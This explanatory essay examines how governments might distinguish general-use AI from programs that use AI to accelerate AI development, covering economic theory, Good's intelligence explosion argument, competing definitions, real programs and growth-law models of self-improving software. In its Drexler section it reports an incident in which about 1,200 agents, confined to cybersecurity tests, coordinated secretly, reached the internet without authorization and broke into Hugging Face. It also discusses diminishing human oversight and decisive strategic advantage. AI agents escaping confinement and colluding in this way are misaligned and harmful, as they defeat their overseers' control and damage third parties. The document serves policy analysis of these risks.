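# AI for general use and AI programs built to speed up AI development: the distinction and why it matters to governments

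## One technology, two kinds of use

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems for general use are computer programs that can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, reading images or producing software. Hospitals, law firms and freight companies use them. The companies that build them also use them to research and engineer the next, more capable system. Some researchers, several of them at those companies, argue that AI that builds AI needs a kind of government attention that a hospital's software does not, above all when a company or state organizes the work into a program to develop stronger systems sooner.

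Suppose a hospital and an AI laboratory run the same model. In the hospital, it turns the recording of a consultation into a draft clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. The signed note becomes a patient record for the patient, the doctor and the next clinic to treat the patient. If the drafts are good, the doctor can see more people in a day, but this work does not change the model.

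In the laboratory, the model receives a file of code that trains a smaller model. It changes the code, starts a training experiment, reads the results and tries again. The laboratory gets a better way of making models, which it can use in its next system. Everyone else, including doctors who write clinical notes, benefits only later, if the laboratory releases that system.

The hospital is an illustration, but the laboratory is close to a test that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes in *When AI builds itself* (2026). At each new release, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. People set the goal and the measure of success beforehand. This is a company's account of its own product, and a test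 is tidier than real research. But the task is a real piece of AI development, because code that trains a model faster leaves hardware free for the next experiment.

### How a laboratory makes a model

A model is a very large collection of numbers and a program that uses them to turn an input (a recording, a question, a file of code) into an output. Training sets the numbers. The developer shows the model examples, or lets it attempt tasks that a computer can mark, and after each round an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve the results. Once training ends, anybody with a copy of the model and suitable hardware can run it. The hospital only runs the model, or pays a company to run it, while the laboratory also has it start the training of other models.

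Both kinds of use take compute, the hardware and running time needed to train models, test ideas and run finished systems. Training a leading model takes a great deal of it. *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that organizations with few resources can use systems that others have trained, while those with the most compute have the advantage in building original ones. A provincial hospital can therefore adopt AI fairly easily, but only a handful of organizations can do research at the front of the field. Unlike the hospital, those organizations must also divide their hardware between running the models that do the research and running the experiments those models propose.

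The research follows a fairly regular series of steps, and most ideas fail at one of them. First, someone suspects, for example, that a model will learn arithmetic better if the easy examples come early in training. Researchers then write the code for the change and run an experiment, usually on a small model because that costs less. They train one version in the old order and one in the new, and evaluate both on a set of tests. If the gain looks real and seems likely to hold for larger models, the laboratory includes the change in a full training run, which can last three months or more.

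Anthropic divides AI development into engineering, which includes writing code, building infrastructure and supervising training, and research, which includes choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Anthropic says that Claude now carries out much of the work in both, and that people still choose most of the goals.

Four terms distinguish these cases. The hospital's work is sector use: AI doing work outside AI development. General capability development means making models better at a wide range of tasks, whether people or AI systems do the research. For years people did it while writing all the code themselves. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do some or all of that research and engineering. An acceleration program is an organized effort to use automated AI research at scale to produce more capable AI sooner. A researcher who asks a chatbot to repair ten lines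 of code has automated a small part of AI research but is not running an acceleration program. Deciding when automated research amounts to a program requires more exact criteria than a one-sentence definition can give.

### A technology for the whole economy

Economists had a category for technologies like AI well before today's systems existed. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) set it out in *General Purpose Technologies*, which the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. A general-purpose technology, as the idea is usually stated, is used in many sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. The electric motor is a standard example. It changed manufacturing, farming, shops and house-building, but each had to develop new equipment and new ways of organizing work before it got the full benefit.

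AI fits the description at least roughly. The CNAS analysts compared it to electricity or the combustion engine and rejected the comparison with a single weapon. In *Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure*, a study of China's AI policy, Ding (2022) thought it too early to rank AI with electricity but saw signs that it was on the same path. Image analysis came sixth in a ranking of patent classes by general-purpose potential, based on data from 2005 to 2010. In a study of job advertisements, machine learning looked more likely to qualify as a general-purpose technology than blockchain, nanotechnology or 3D printing. Both studies predate today's large models, so they are evidence about AI techniques in general but only weak evidence about what current systems can do.

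In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account, a general-purpose technology and its users influence each other, which makes it harder to separate the hospital from the laboratory. When a hospital reorganizes its work around AI notes, its fees and demands give the developer a reason to improve the model, and the improved model then attracts new customers. Sector use therefore speeds up AI progress too, but through a market, at the pace of contracts and budgets. It supplies money, demand and perhaps data, while the laboratory's use of the model supplies the research work directly.

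The two cases also lead to different advice. Economists worry that a general-purpose technology will improve and spread too slowly, because neither the developer nor the hospital captures the whole gain from its own inventions and each tends to invest too little. Ding concludes that governments should favour open flows of information and coordination between the developers and the many industries that could use their work. That advice is sensible for clinical notes, but people who worry about acceleration programs fear that progress will come too fast. A government that treated automated AI research only as a general-purpose technology would be inclined to encourage it.

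### Inventions that help people invent

A second idea from economics is closer to laboratory work. It began with *Hybrid Corn*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago in which Griliches (1957) asked why American farmers adopted hybrid seed much earlier in some places than in others.

In the breeding method he described, a breeder first makes corn plants fertilize themselves for four years or more and discards the poor ones. The surviving "inbred lines" are weak and yield little, but crossing two unrelated lines restores their vigour, and some of the offspring do markedly better than the original varieties. At first the method was commercially useless. The crossed seed had to grow on one of the weak parents, so it was scarce and expensive, and the kernels did not suit ordinary planting machines. In 1918 Donald Jones, at the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, solved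 the seed problem by proposing the double cross, in which two of these hybrids are crossed with each other. Hybrid seed went from 6 per cent of Iowa's corn acreage in 1935 to 90 per cent in 1940.

But no single hybrid suited the whole country. Breeders had to develop separate ones for each area, and the southern states got theirs much later than Iowa. Griliches therefore called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing". Hybrid corn spread as a procedure that breeders could reuse to produce new varieties.

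Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) applied the phrase to AI in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, first circulated as a working paper in March 2018. Their opening case is Atomwise, a start-up that trained neural networks (the kind of model behind most current AI) to predict which candidate molecules would be biologically active, so that chemists could test fewer of them by hand. No new drug found this way had reached the market when they wrote, but their argument rested on a more general procedure, prediction from large bodies of data, which many sciences could adopt and which might change the problems scientists try to solve.

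Cockburn and colleagues also distinguished two easily confused properties of a tool, how widely it applies and whether it changes the way people invent. Genetically engineered laboratory mice transformed biomedical research but have no use in aerospace engineering. Optical lenses had both properties. They helped people see when used in spectacles, and they opened whole fields of science when used in microscopes and telescopes. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, seemed to them to have both properties too, and they warned that economists poorly understood technologies that combine the two.

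The lens has an everyday use and a scientific one, as AI does in the hospital and the laboratory. But in the older cases, the tool and its product are different things. Hybrid corn fed people and livestock but did not do the work of breeding better corn. A drug that Atomwise's software helps to find does not improve the software. The laboratory's model, however, is used to develop other models. If it does this well, the product is a model that is better at the same job, and the laboratory can use it in place of the old one. Sorting tools by breadth and by their effect on invention can identify AI as an exceptionally powerful tool, but it does not by itself explain what happens when a tool takes over its own improvement.

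### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself. He expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, and so he called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

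Good wrote that the machine would be the last necessary invention, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later writers often drop that condition, but Vernor Vinge quoted the whole sentence in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good thought such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, and he was wrong.

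Good's missed date doesn't refute his argument, but the argument has gaps. The AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, introducing the same passage, noted that many people had since questioned it. Good showed at most that a better designer could exist. He left open how much better each generation would be and how long it would take to make. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a machine that designs its successor could produce a series of small gains that eventually stops. Good also treated design as a matter of thinking, but AI research now depends heavily on experiments, which take compute and time however clever the experimenter is.

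Present-day writers start from a less demanding premise. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how an explosion could begin with AI systems that are good at some research tasks, rather than a machine that outdoes every person at everything. These systems add to a laboratory's workforce. The larger workforce produces better systems, which take on more tasks and do them faster, and the workforce grows again. Chan, Winter and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

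Chan and colleagues concede that feedback loops of this sort are old. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips, and nobody treats that as an emergency. Automated AI research may differ in two ways. First, design software helps engineers who remain necessary, whereas AI systems could replace people on more and more of the steps, so that each advance speeds up a larger part of the process. Chan and colleagues say only that this "may" distinguish the new loop, and they are right to hedge, because it is not yet known how far the replacement will go. Second, better chips have to wait for manufacturing and construction that can take years, while a laboratory can put an improved model to work on research almost at once.

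### From a laboratory experiment to a concern of state

An experiment on training code raises a separate concern for governments only if a chain of further claims is true, and each claim could be false even if the one before it is true.

The first step in the argument is that AI systems improve AI research enough to speed up progress, despite scarce compute and the growing difficulty of new advances. If that happens, a lead should widen. A laboratory or state that starts using AI this way a few months before its rivals would gain more in those months than it used to gain in years, so its lead in capability would grow even if its lead in time stayed the same. This second step assumes that rivals cannot copy the results or buy access to them, though they often could with earlier technologies.

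The next step is from a wide lead to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals together. The leader would have to turn better models into military or economic power before anybody else caught up or found a defence. Chan and colleagues say only that a state could turn a small lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. They add that the spread of the technology might instead preserve the balance of power, and that progress in fields where defence has the advantage could make relations between states more stable.

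The last link is how governments react. A rival state that expects to lose everything once an acceleration program succeeds has a reason to threaten or attack the program before then. Hospitals' use of AI note-taking software gives other states no comparable reason to attack. The program's own government also has reasons to act, some of which hold even if no lead ever becomes decisive. A company can use its best models on its own research for months before it releases anything, so an acceleration program may be well under way before any official knows about it. As AI systems take over more of the research, the company's staff have fewer chances to notice that something has gone wrong, and they may eventually lose some of the skill needed to fix it.

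## What counts as a program to speed up AI development

Sector use, general capability development and automated AI research often occur together, but any of them can happen without the others. For instance, a company could have AI agents run hundreds of experiments to shrink a speech recognizer to fit in a hearing aid. That would be automated AI research, but it wouldn't make any model better at a wide range of tasks.

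A government that wants to treat acceleration programs differently from general-use AI needs a test that excludes products like hospital note-taking software and hearing aids but identifies acceleration programs early enough for the government to act.

### What the published definitions include

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, defines automated AI research as the use of AI systems to design, train or improve other AI systems, usually newer ones. Its examples include neural architecture search, a technique dating from 2016 in which an algorithm tries out designs for a neural network. The definition correctly implies that AI has automated some AI research for about ten years, but it is too broad to single out anything new.

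*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. The paper defines AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. This includes collecting data, inventing training methods and making better chips, to the extent that the chips help improve AI. It defines automation as any use of AI that speeds up progress in this work.

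Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, give a similar definition in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*: any use of AI "to accelerate" AI research and development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) leaves speed out of its definition, which covers the use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, including research on safety and security as well as on capabilities.

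These differences can change whether a piece of work counts. Suppose an engineer at an AI laboratory gives a coding task to a model, then spends an afternoon correcting the result and saves no time. Toner and colleagues mention a study in which AI tools slowed some software developers down. The engineer has automated a piece of AI research under the definitions from Stix and colleagues and from Chan, Padarath and colleagues, because a model did the work. Under the CSET wording she has not, because nothing went faster. The Institute for Progress wording could be read either way, since she used the model to save time but did not save any. The published definitions therefore rest on different criteria, and they all define an activity that one person can carry out in an afternoon, not a program.

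Fist and colleagues reserve "fully automated" for the case in which AI systems run the entire research process, and Toner and colleagues use the term in much the same way. Stix and colleagues divide the wide range of uses short of full automation by how much people delegate. An employee may consult a model for help with her own work, or hand part of that work to the model and use the result. At the highest level of delegation, the model acts as a virtual worker that makes its own decisions on a whole project or even replaces a team.

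Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, then running experiments, then proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them, and setting the direction of research at the top. They do not separate AI that helps researchers from AI that replaces them, because real work mixes the two.

Full automation would be a poor threshold for government attention, although it would be the easiest to state. Toner and colleagues warn that evidence about the highest levels of automation may appear only shortly before full automation arrives. A laboratory could also speed up its research a great deal while people still chose the direction. A useful definition of an acceleration program therefore has to include partial automation without counting every case of an engineer asking a model for help.

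### A development process, without a self-modifying machine

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, that AI could improve AI without a single system that rewrites itself. Good's argument about a machine that designs better machines encourages people to look for such a system, but Drexler pointed out that research and development already consists of separate tasks that people can inspect, reorganize and automate one at a time. One program might search for better network designs while another looks for better training algorithms. Each produces a stable component, and developers combine these components to build the next generation of tools.

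Drexler argued that if advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, they will do the same to the parts of AI research that people still do, since those are human tasks too. The conclusion follows, but the assumption already contains most of it, and Drexler made no claim about how fast this would happen. He expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. He also warned that people who thought only about full automation would overlook how much partial automation could speed up further automation.

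If Drexler is right, a government has to classify a development process, made up of staff, hardware and many AI tools. Two companies could hold identical copies of a model while only one runs an acceleration program. His account also partly supports the separation between hospital and laboratory. He observed that a translation service does not need the apparatus of an AI developer, and that development can take far more data, computation and time than any single service. The separation is incomplete, however. Drexler noted that developers of self-driving cars can collect driving experience from every car in use and put it into the next version. A developer of clinical software might do the same with doctors' corrections.

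Drexler disagreed with the people who now worry about acceleration programs about where the danger lies. He thought that the basic technology could improve in an open-ended, recursive and fast way without causing trouble, and that the applications people then released needed careful management. This depends on the systems used in development keeping to their assigned tasks. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, each assigned to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents got onto the internet without authorization and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing models is part of developing them, so the incident counts against Drexler's view that the improvement process itself need not cause trouble. It does not undermine his description of improvement as a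 distributed process, which fits present-day laboratories fairly well.

### Purpose, capability, use and effect

The developer's purpose is an obvious place to start, but a company's overall ambition is too broad a test. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that all the leading laboratories were "quite focused" on AI that improves itself, according to Fist and colleagues. If that ambition were enough, AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, would be part of an acceleration program because of who made it. Hardly anyone would call it one, since biologists use it to study proteins and nobody trains models with it.

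Purpose therefore has to mean the purpose of a particular project. Even that can be misleading, because a laboratory that automates its research to save on salaries may speed up AI development without intending to. Companies can also easily change what they say about their purposes.

Capability seems more objective because an outsider can test it, but a test doesn't show what people use a system for. Stix and colleagues point out that AI research is both something a system can do and something people may use it for. Chan, Padarath and colleagues observe that generally available products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code automate software engineering, a key part of AI research. They also cite a 2025 survey in which 47 per cent of developers said they used AI tools every day. Most of those developers do not build AI models. A capability test would not distinguish a payroll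 programmer from an AI laboratory using the same coding assistant.

Judging by actual use separates those two customers, but it works less well for AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluation scores them, and the system builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind's researchers used it to improve, among other things, components the company uses to train AI, which is plainly automated AI research.

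It is less clear whether AlphaEvolve's work amounts to a program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, cautions that finishing one task faster need not shorten the full development cycle. If a task takes up a tenth of the cycle and AI does it ten times as fast, the whole cycle shrinks by only 9 per cent. AlphaEvolve also worked on problems that people had chosen and could score automatically, which leaves out much of the upper part of the ladder. A test based on use alone would class AlphaEvolve's work on one component with a laboratory where AI agents do most of the research.

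People worry about the pace of AI progress, but an effect on pace is too broad a test for what counts as an acceleration program. The fees that hospitals pay for AI can bring the next training run forward, so a hospital's contract would count as part of such a program, along with investors' money and the power supply. Toner and colleagues list raising money among the functions on which an organization's AI research depends, but a test that counted every source of money would not single out any organization.

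A program's effects also take time to show up. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that researchers need a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. Fist and colleagues report that, as of August 2026, Anthropic's tests suggested that capabilities had begun to grow faster, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup. An acceleration program might have no measurable effect in its first six months, and a government that waited to see one would lose that time.

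### Use at scale, with the aim of speed

The best definition combines actual use, scale and purpose. A developer runs an acceleration program if AI systems do a substantial part of its AI research and engineering, it organizes staff and compute to increase that share, and it aims to get more capable AI sooner. If a developer's budget conflicts with its stated aim, the budget is better evidence. A laboratory that automated its research to save on salaries, for example, would qualify if it spent the savings on more experiments to develop stronger models.

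Capability and effect are still useful for other purposes. A capability test helps a government decide which developers to question. Chan, Winter and colleagues similarly suggest that the stronger reporting requirements make the most sense for companies whose systems lead in AI research skill or pass some meaningful threshold. Governments can use effect to judge afterwards how much a program mattered.

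Under this test, AlphaFold counts as sector use, in biology, and so does the hospital's contract. The coding assistant counts as sector use when it writes payroll software and as automated AI research when it writes training code. AlphaEvolve's work on training is automated AI research. Whether that work is part of an acceleration program depends on what else Google DeepMind uses AI systems for and how much hardware it gives them. AI-assisted chip design and automated safety research are harder to classify.

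Whether using AI to design chips counts depends on what the chips are for. A firm that designs processors for washing machines this way is an example of sector use, but an AI company that uses the same software to design processors for its own training runs is improving AI through hardware. Toner and colleagues include this in AI research, while Stix and colleagues' definition does not clearly cover it. It seems right to include it, because a program could speed up AI progress through better chips as well as better code. However, new chips take a long time to arrive, so governments would have more warning of this part of a program than of an improvement in training software.

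The published definitions disagree most directly about automated safety research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues count safety work as AI research, while Toner and colleagues' definition covers only work that improves capabilities, which seems to exclude it. The question is already a practical one. Fist and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open safety problem and did better than two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. A test based on use alone would class this work with acceleration, which would be perverse because governments that worry about acceleration mostly want more safety research.

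Judged by purpose, automated safety research is not a program to speed up AI development, but it can still have that effect. Agents that test safety ideas can later be used to test training methods. Better tools for checking AI-written code would also let a laboratory delegate more of its capability research. Automation could free researchers to spend more time on oversight, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers might use that time to advance capabilities instead. They advise companies to measure separately how much AI speeds up safety research and capability research. Without separate figures, a laboratory could describe almost any automated research as safety work, and outsiders would have little basis for disagreeing.

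### Four real programs

Official language is a poor guide to whether a program is meant to speed up AI development. For example, in the November 2025 executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), President Trump compared the new program's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. The comparison suggests a race to build the most powerful AI.

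The order defines the Genesis Mission as an effort "to accelerate the application of AI" to scientific discovery, as quoted in NEI Magazine's *Trump launches Genesis AI science drive*. This definition covers the use of AI rather than its development. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the Department of Energy is to build a "closed-loop" platform for experiments, which usually means that the results of one experiment help to choose the next. McKenzie (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics that the department wants to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Meeting that goal would not require better general models.

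Genesis is therefore mainly sector use, with science as the sector. It also includes some AI development, because the order calls for training "scientific foundation models" (large models that researchers can adapt to many scientific tasks) and for agents that automate research workflows (Federal Register, 2025). Those agents could presumably work on AI as well as on chemistry. BillTrack50's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, an AI-written summary of the order, lists semiconductors among the priority fields, and better chips could speed up AI itself. If the Department of Energy began using the agents and supercomputers to build stronger general models, the classification would have to change, even if the order stayed the same.

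China's AI Plus plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, is easier to classify. It mainly aims to spread AI through industry, science, consumer services, welfare and government, which is sector use on a national scale, and its headline targets concern adoption. The plan also calls for better models and more computing capacity, which is general capability development, but it is not organized around handing AI research over to AI systems.

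OpenAI's plan comes much closer to the definition because its declared object is to automate AI research. Toner and colleagues quote its goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced in October 2025. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that OpenAI reports already using agents that run code to help train, evaluate and secure its future models. It is reasonable to infer that the aim is speed, since a company competing to build the most capable models has little other reason to want such a researcher. OpenAI could still devote the automated researcher largely to safety, and outsiders do not have a full account of how it divides its compute. On the available evidence, though, this is an acceleration program, whether or not OpenAI meets its date.

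In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks. As written, this was a proposal to develop general capabilities as fast as possible, with the explicit aim of reaching AGI first. It did not depend on AI systems doing the research, since a crash program could pursue that aim with human researchers and a great deal of hardware.

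In practice, such a program would almost certainly meet the full definition, because any laboratory it funded would already be using AI for its research. The case also shows a limit of the definition, since a rival government that feared American AGI would probably find the proposal threatening whether people or AI wrote the code.

### Can anyone separate AI research skill from general skill?

All of this assumes that AI research is a distinct activity. A sceptic can reply that it consists largely of writing code, finding errors, reasoning about mathematics and interpreting results. A company that improves a model at these tasks for a bank also improves it for AI research. On this view, every advance in a general model is also an advance in automated AI research, and the two differ only in name.

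This is largely correct as a claim about capability, with two qualifications. First, Fist and colleagues report that models of research automation usually assume two kinds of skill, software engineering and "research taste", which is the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. General training in code may teach more of the engineering than the taste. Second, AI companies are unusually well placed to teach research taste because, as Chan, Winter and colleagues observe, nobody else has comparable data on how those companies work. A developer that trained a model on its own records of successful and failed experiments would be building a specialized research skill that a bank, for example, would not need.

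The other qualification is that skill at AI research may not carry over to other fields. Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about this. Some thought it self-evident that a system good enough to automate AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others expected it to fall far short in fields such as medicine or manufacturing until somebody had gathered data and adapted it at considerable cost. Even if they are right, capability would not distinguish AI for general use from AI built to speed up AI development, because a general-use system that programs well would still be useful to an AI laboratory.

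The better answer to the sceptic is to stop distinguishing between capabilities and instead distinguish between activities, which differ in degree, scale and allocation. An engineer who asks for help with a function and a laboratory that gives an agent a three-month project may use the same model, but the laboratory has delegated far more judgment to it.

The difference in scale could be larger still. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that if AI systems became expert AI researchers at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. A payroll programmer using the same model would have one capable assistant, or perhaps a few.

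The most direct answer to the sceptic is how a developer allocates its resources. The same skill can serve both the bank and the laboratory, but an hour on a particular chip can be used only once, so the developer has to choose between customers, safety work and experiments on the next model. Toner and colleagues propose comparing the compute that a company gives to experiments designed mainly by AI with the compute it gives to those designed mainly by people. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would also track how much of a company's research spending goes to capital rather than staff. Fist and colleagues' version of pacing also relies on allocation. Governments would encourage developers to move compute and talent toward customers, new applications and safety research if automated research crossed a threshold of severe risk.

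One weakness of this answer is that it relies on differences of degree, so somebody has to choose a threshold. Fist and colleagues list several possible thresholds, such as a maximum rate of improvement from one model to the next, but offer them only as illustrations. Chan, Padarath and colleagues say that no single measure tracks automation perfectly and recommend using several together. Another weakness is that a developer can quickly reallocate its hardware, so machines that serve hospitals during the day could run experiments at night.

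The coding assistant is also hard to classify when the customer is another AI laboratory. Suppose a company sells access to its model to a laboratory that uses it to train a competing system. The seller's accounts would list those hours on the chips as service to a customer, just like the hospital's. But the hours are also automated AI research, and possibly a large part of the buyer's acceleration program. A regulator who looked only at how the seller divided its hardware between customers and its own research would misclassify that time.

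## Whether AI that improves AI compounds

The case for governments to give special attention to AI programs that speed up AI development depends on compounding, in which each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. A laboratory that hands its research over to AI systems might instead get a single gain, such as running experiments twice as fast as before, and then continue at that speed. Governments would then have little reason to treat its program differently from any other investment in productivity.

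*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between feedback loops, self-sustaining acceleration and an "intelligence explosion", which people often confuse. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's outputs later become its inputs, and AI has had such loops for a long time. Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger claim, that AI systems are enough to speed up progress even if nobody adds researchers or hardware. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" only for a mathematical extreme in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. The definition from Chan, Winter and colleagues requires far less, only that years of progress be compressed into months or less.

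### How the loop works

If AI systems become as good at AI research as human experts, a laboratory can run as many of these researchers as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that this would be at least millions, based on how many tokens, or word fragments, the hardware can generate. OpenAI has enough hardware to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say this could be too high or too low by a factor of about ten.

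These automated researchers look for software advances, which include better training data, algorithms and code, as well as better-run research. Some advances reduce the compute that a model needs for a given task. If an advance halves that compute, the same chips can run the equivalent of 40 million researchers. Other advances let the same hardware train a more capable model. The number of copies may not change, but they can do research that the previous model could not. Either way, the laboratory starts its next round of research with a stronger workforce.

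Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The estimate is rough because the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, and part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware.

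AI can also help design better chips, but this feedback loop is slower because factories have to make each new generation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) compares how long different loops take. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips, could take decades, while improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly unless the model itself improves. The number of AI chips produced is doubling roughly every year, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, so hardware would add to any acceleration. Most of the debate still concerns software alone, because software could change a great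 deal before the next generation of chips arrives.

### A growth law for software

A feedback loop in which AI improves AI does not necessarily speed up progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a model better at general tasks may not help with the research that is holding development back, and that more research may not produce a better model. The existence of feedback "supplies no growth law by itself", so most studies of the question borrow one that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of ideas in a whole economy.

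Let A stand for software efficiency, meaning how much a laboratory can do with a given amount of compute, and let L stand for research labour. Then:

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

The constant k sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve software twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. For instance, AI laboratories gained a good deal by removing duplicated text from their training data, but they could make that discovery only once.

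If a laboratory doubles its researchers, software improves faster at first, but growth slows as the remaining ideas get harder to find. By the time growth returns to its original rate, A has multiplied by 2^(λ/β). The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. Doubling the researchers therefore doubles software efficiency if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

Full automation turns this into a loop. When AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling their efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so L rises in proportion to A. If r is above 1, doubling the researchers more than doubles efficiency, which in turn more than doubles the number of researchers, and growth accelerates. If r is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles efficiency, so software keeps improving but growth slows. Substituting A for L makes the growth rate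 proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is larger than β. Chan and colleagues derive the same expression and threshold in their supplement.

The table below applies the law to five doublings, which together make software 32 times as efficient. It assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months. All times are in months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total |
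|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 59.3 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 30.0 |
| 1.5 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 19.9 |

A fairly small difference in r therefore changes the time needed for five doublings from less than two years to almost five years. λ does not change the threshold, but it affects how strongly growth speeds up or slows down on either side of it. With r at 1.5 and λ at 0.5, five doublings would take about 24 months instead of 20.

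### What researchers have estimated

The best-known estimates of r come from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025). They compared the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They used the number of published papers in each field as a stand-in for the number of researchers. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

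The uncertainty is large. Ho and Whitfill put a 90 per cent probability on the true value for language models being between 1.07 and 3.21. Their ranges for the other two fields started at 0.73 and 0.38, well below the threshold, and ended above 2.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. Counting papers within one field misses ideas borrowed from another. For example, transformers, the design behind today's language models, use a type of connection inspired by work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant. When they instead measured research effort by the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022, they got an r of about 0.96. The estimate can therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on what is counted as research effort.

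Chan and colleagues identify two more problems with estimates of r. First, laboratories were rapidly acquiring more compute during the years the data cover, and some algorithms only show large gains when a lot of compute is available, so some of the progress attributed to software might not have happened on a fixed stock of chips. Second, the available estimates measure how efficiently laboratories train models, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently the models run, and nobody knows whether r is similar for both. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that laboratories make after the main training run, so r could be higher than estimated.

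Chan and colleagues nevertheless use the averages from the three fields, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, to work out how fast progress could accelerate. With these values, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 31 per cent, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on an estimate of the current pace of software progress. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

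This result assumes that AI systems already do all the research and that neither compute nor data runs short. It also assumes that the exponents stay constant while software becomes roughly 500 times as efficient, although r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits. A λ of 1.40 is an unusual assumption, since it means that twice as many researchers achieve more than twice as much. Ord and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, both cap λ at 1. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the 17 months would become about 23. On the other hand, the calculation starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump when millions of automated researchers start work, which would shorten the time.

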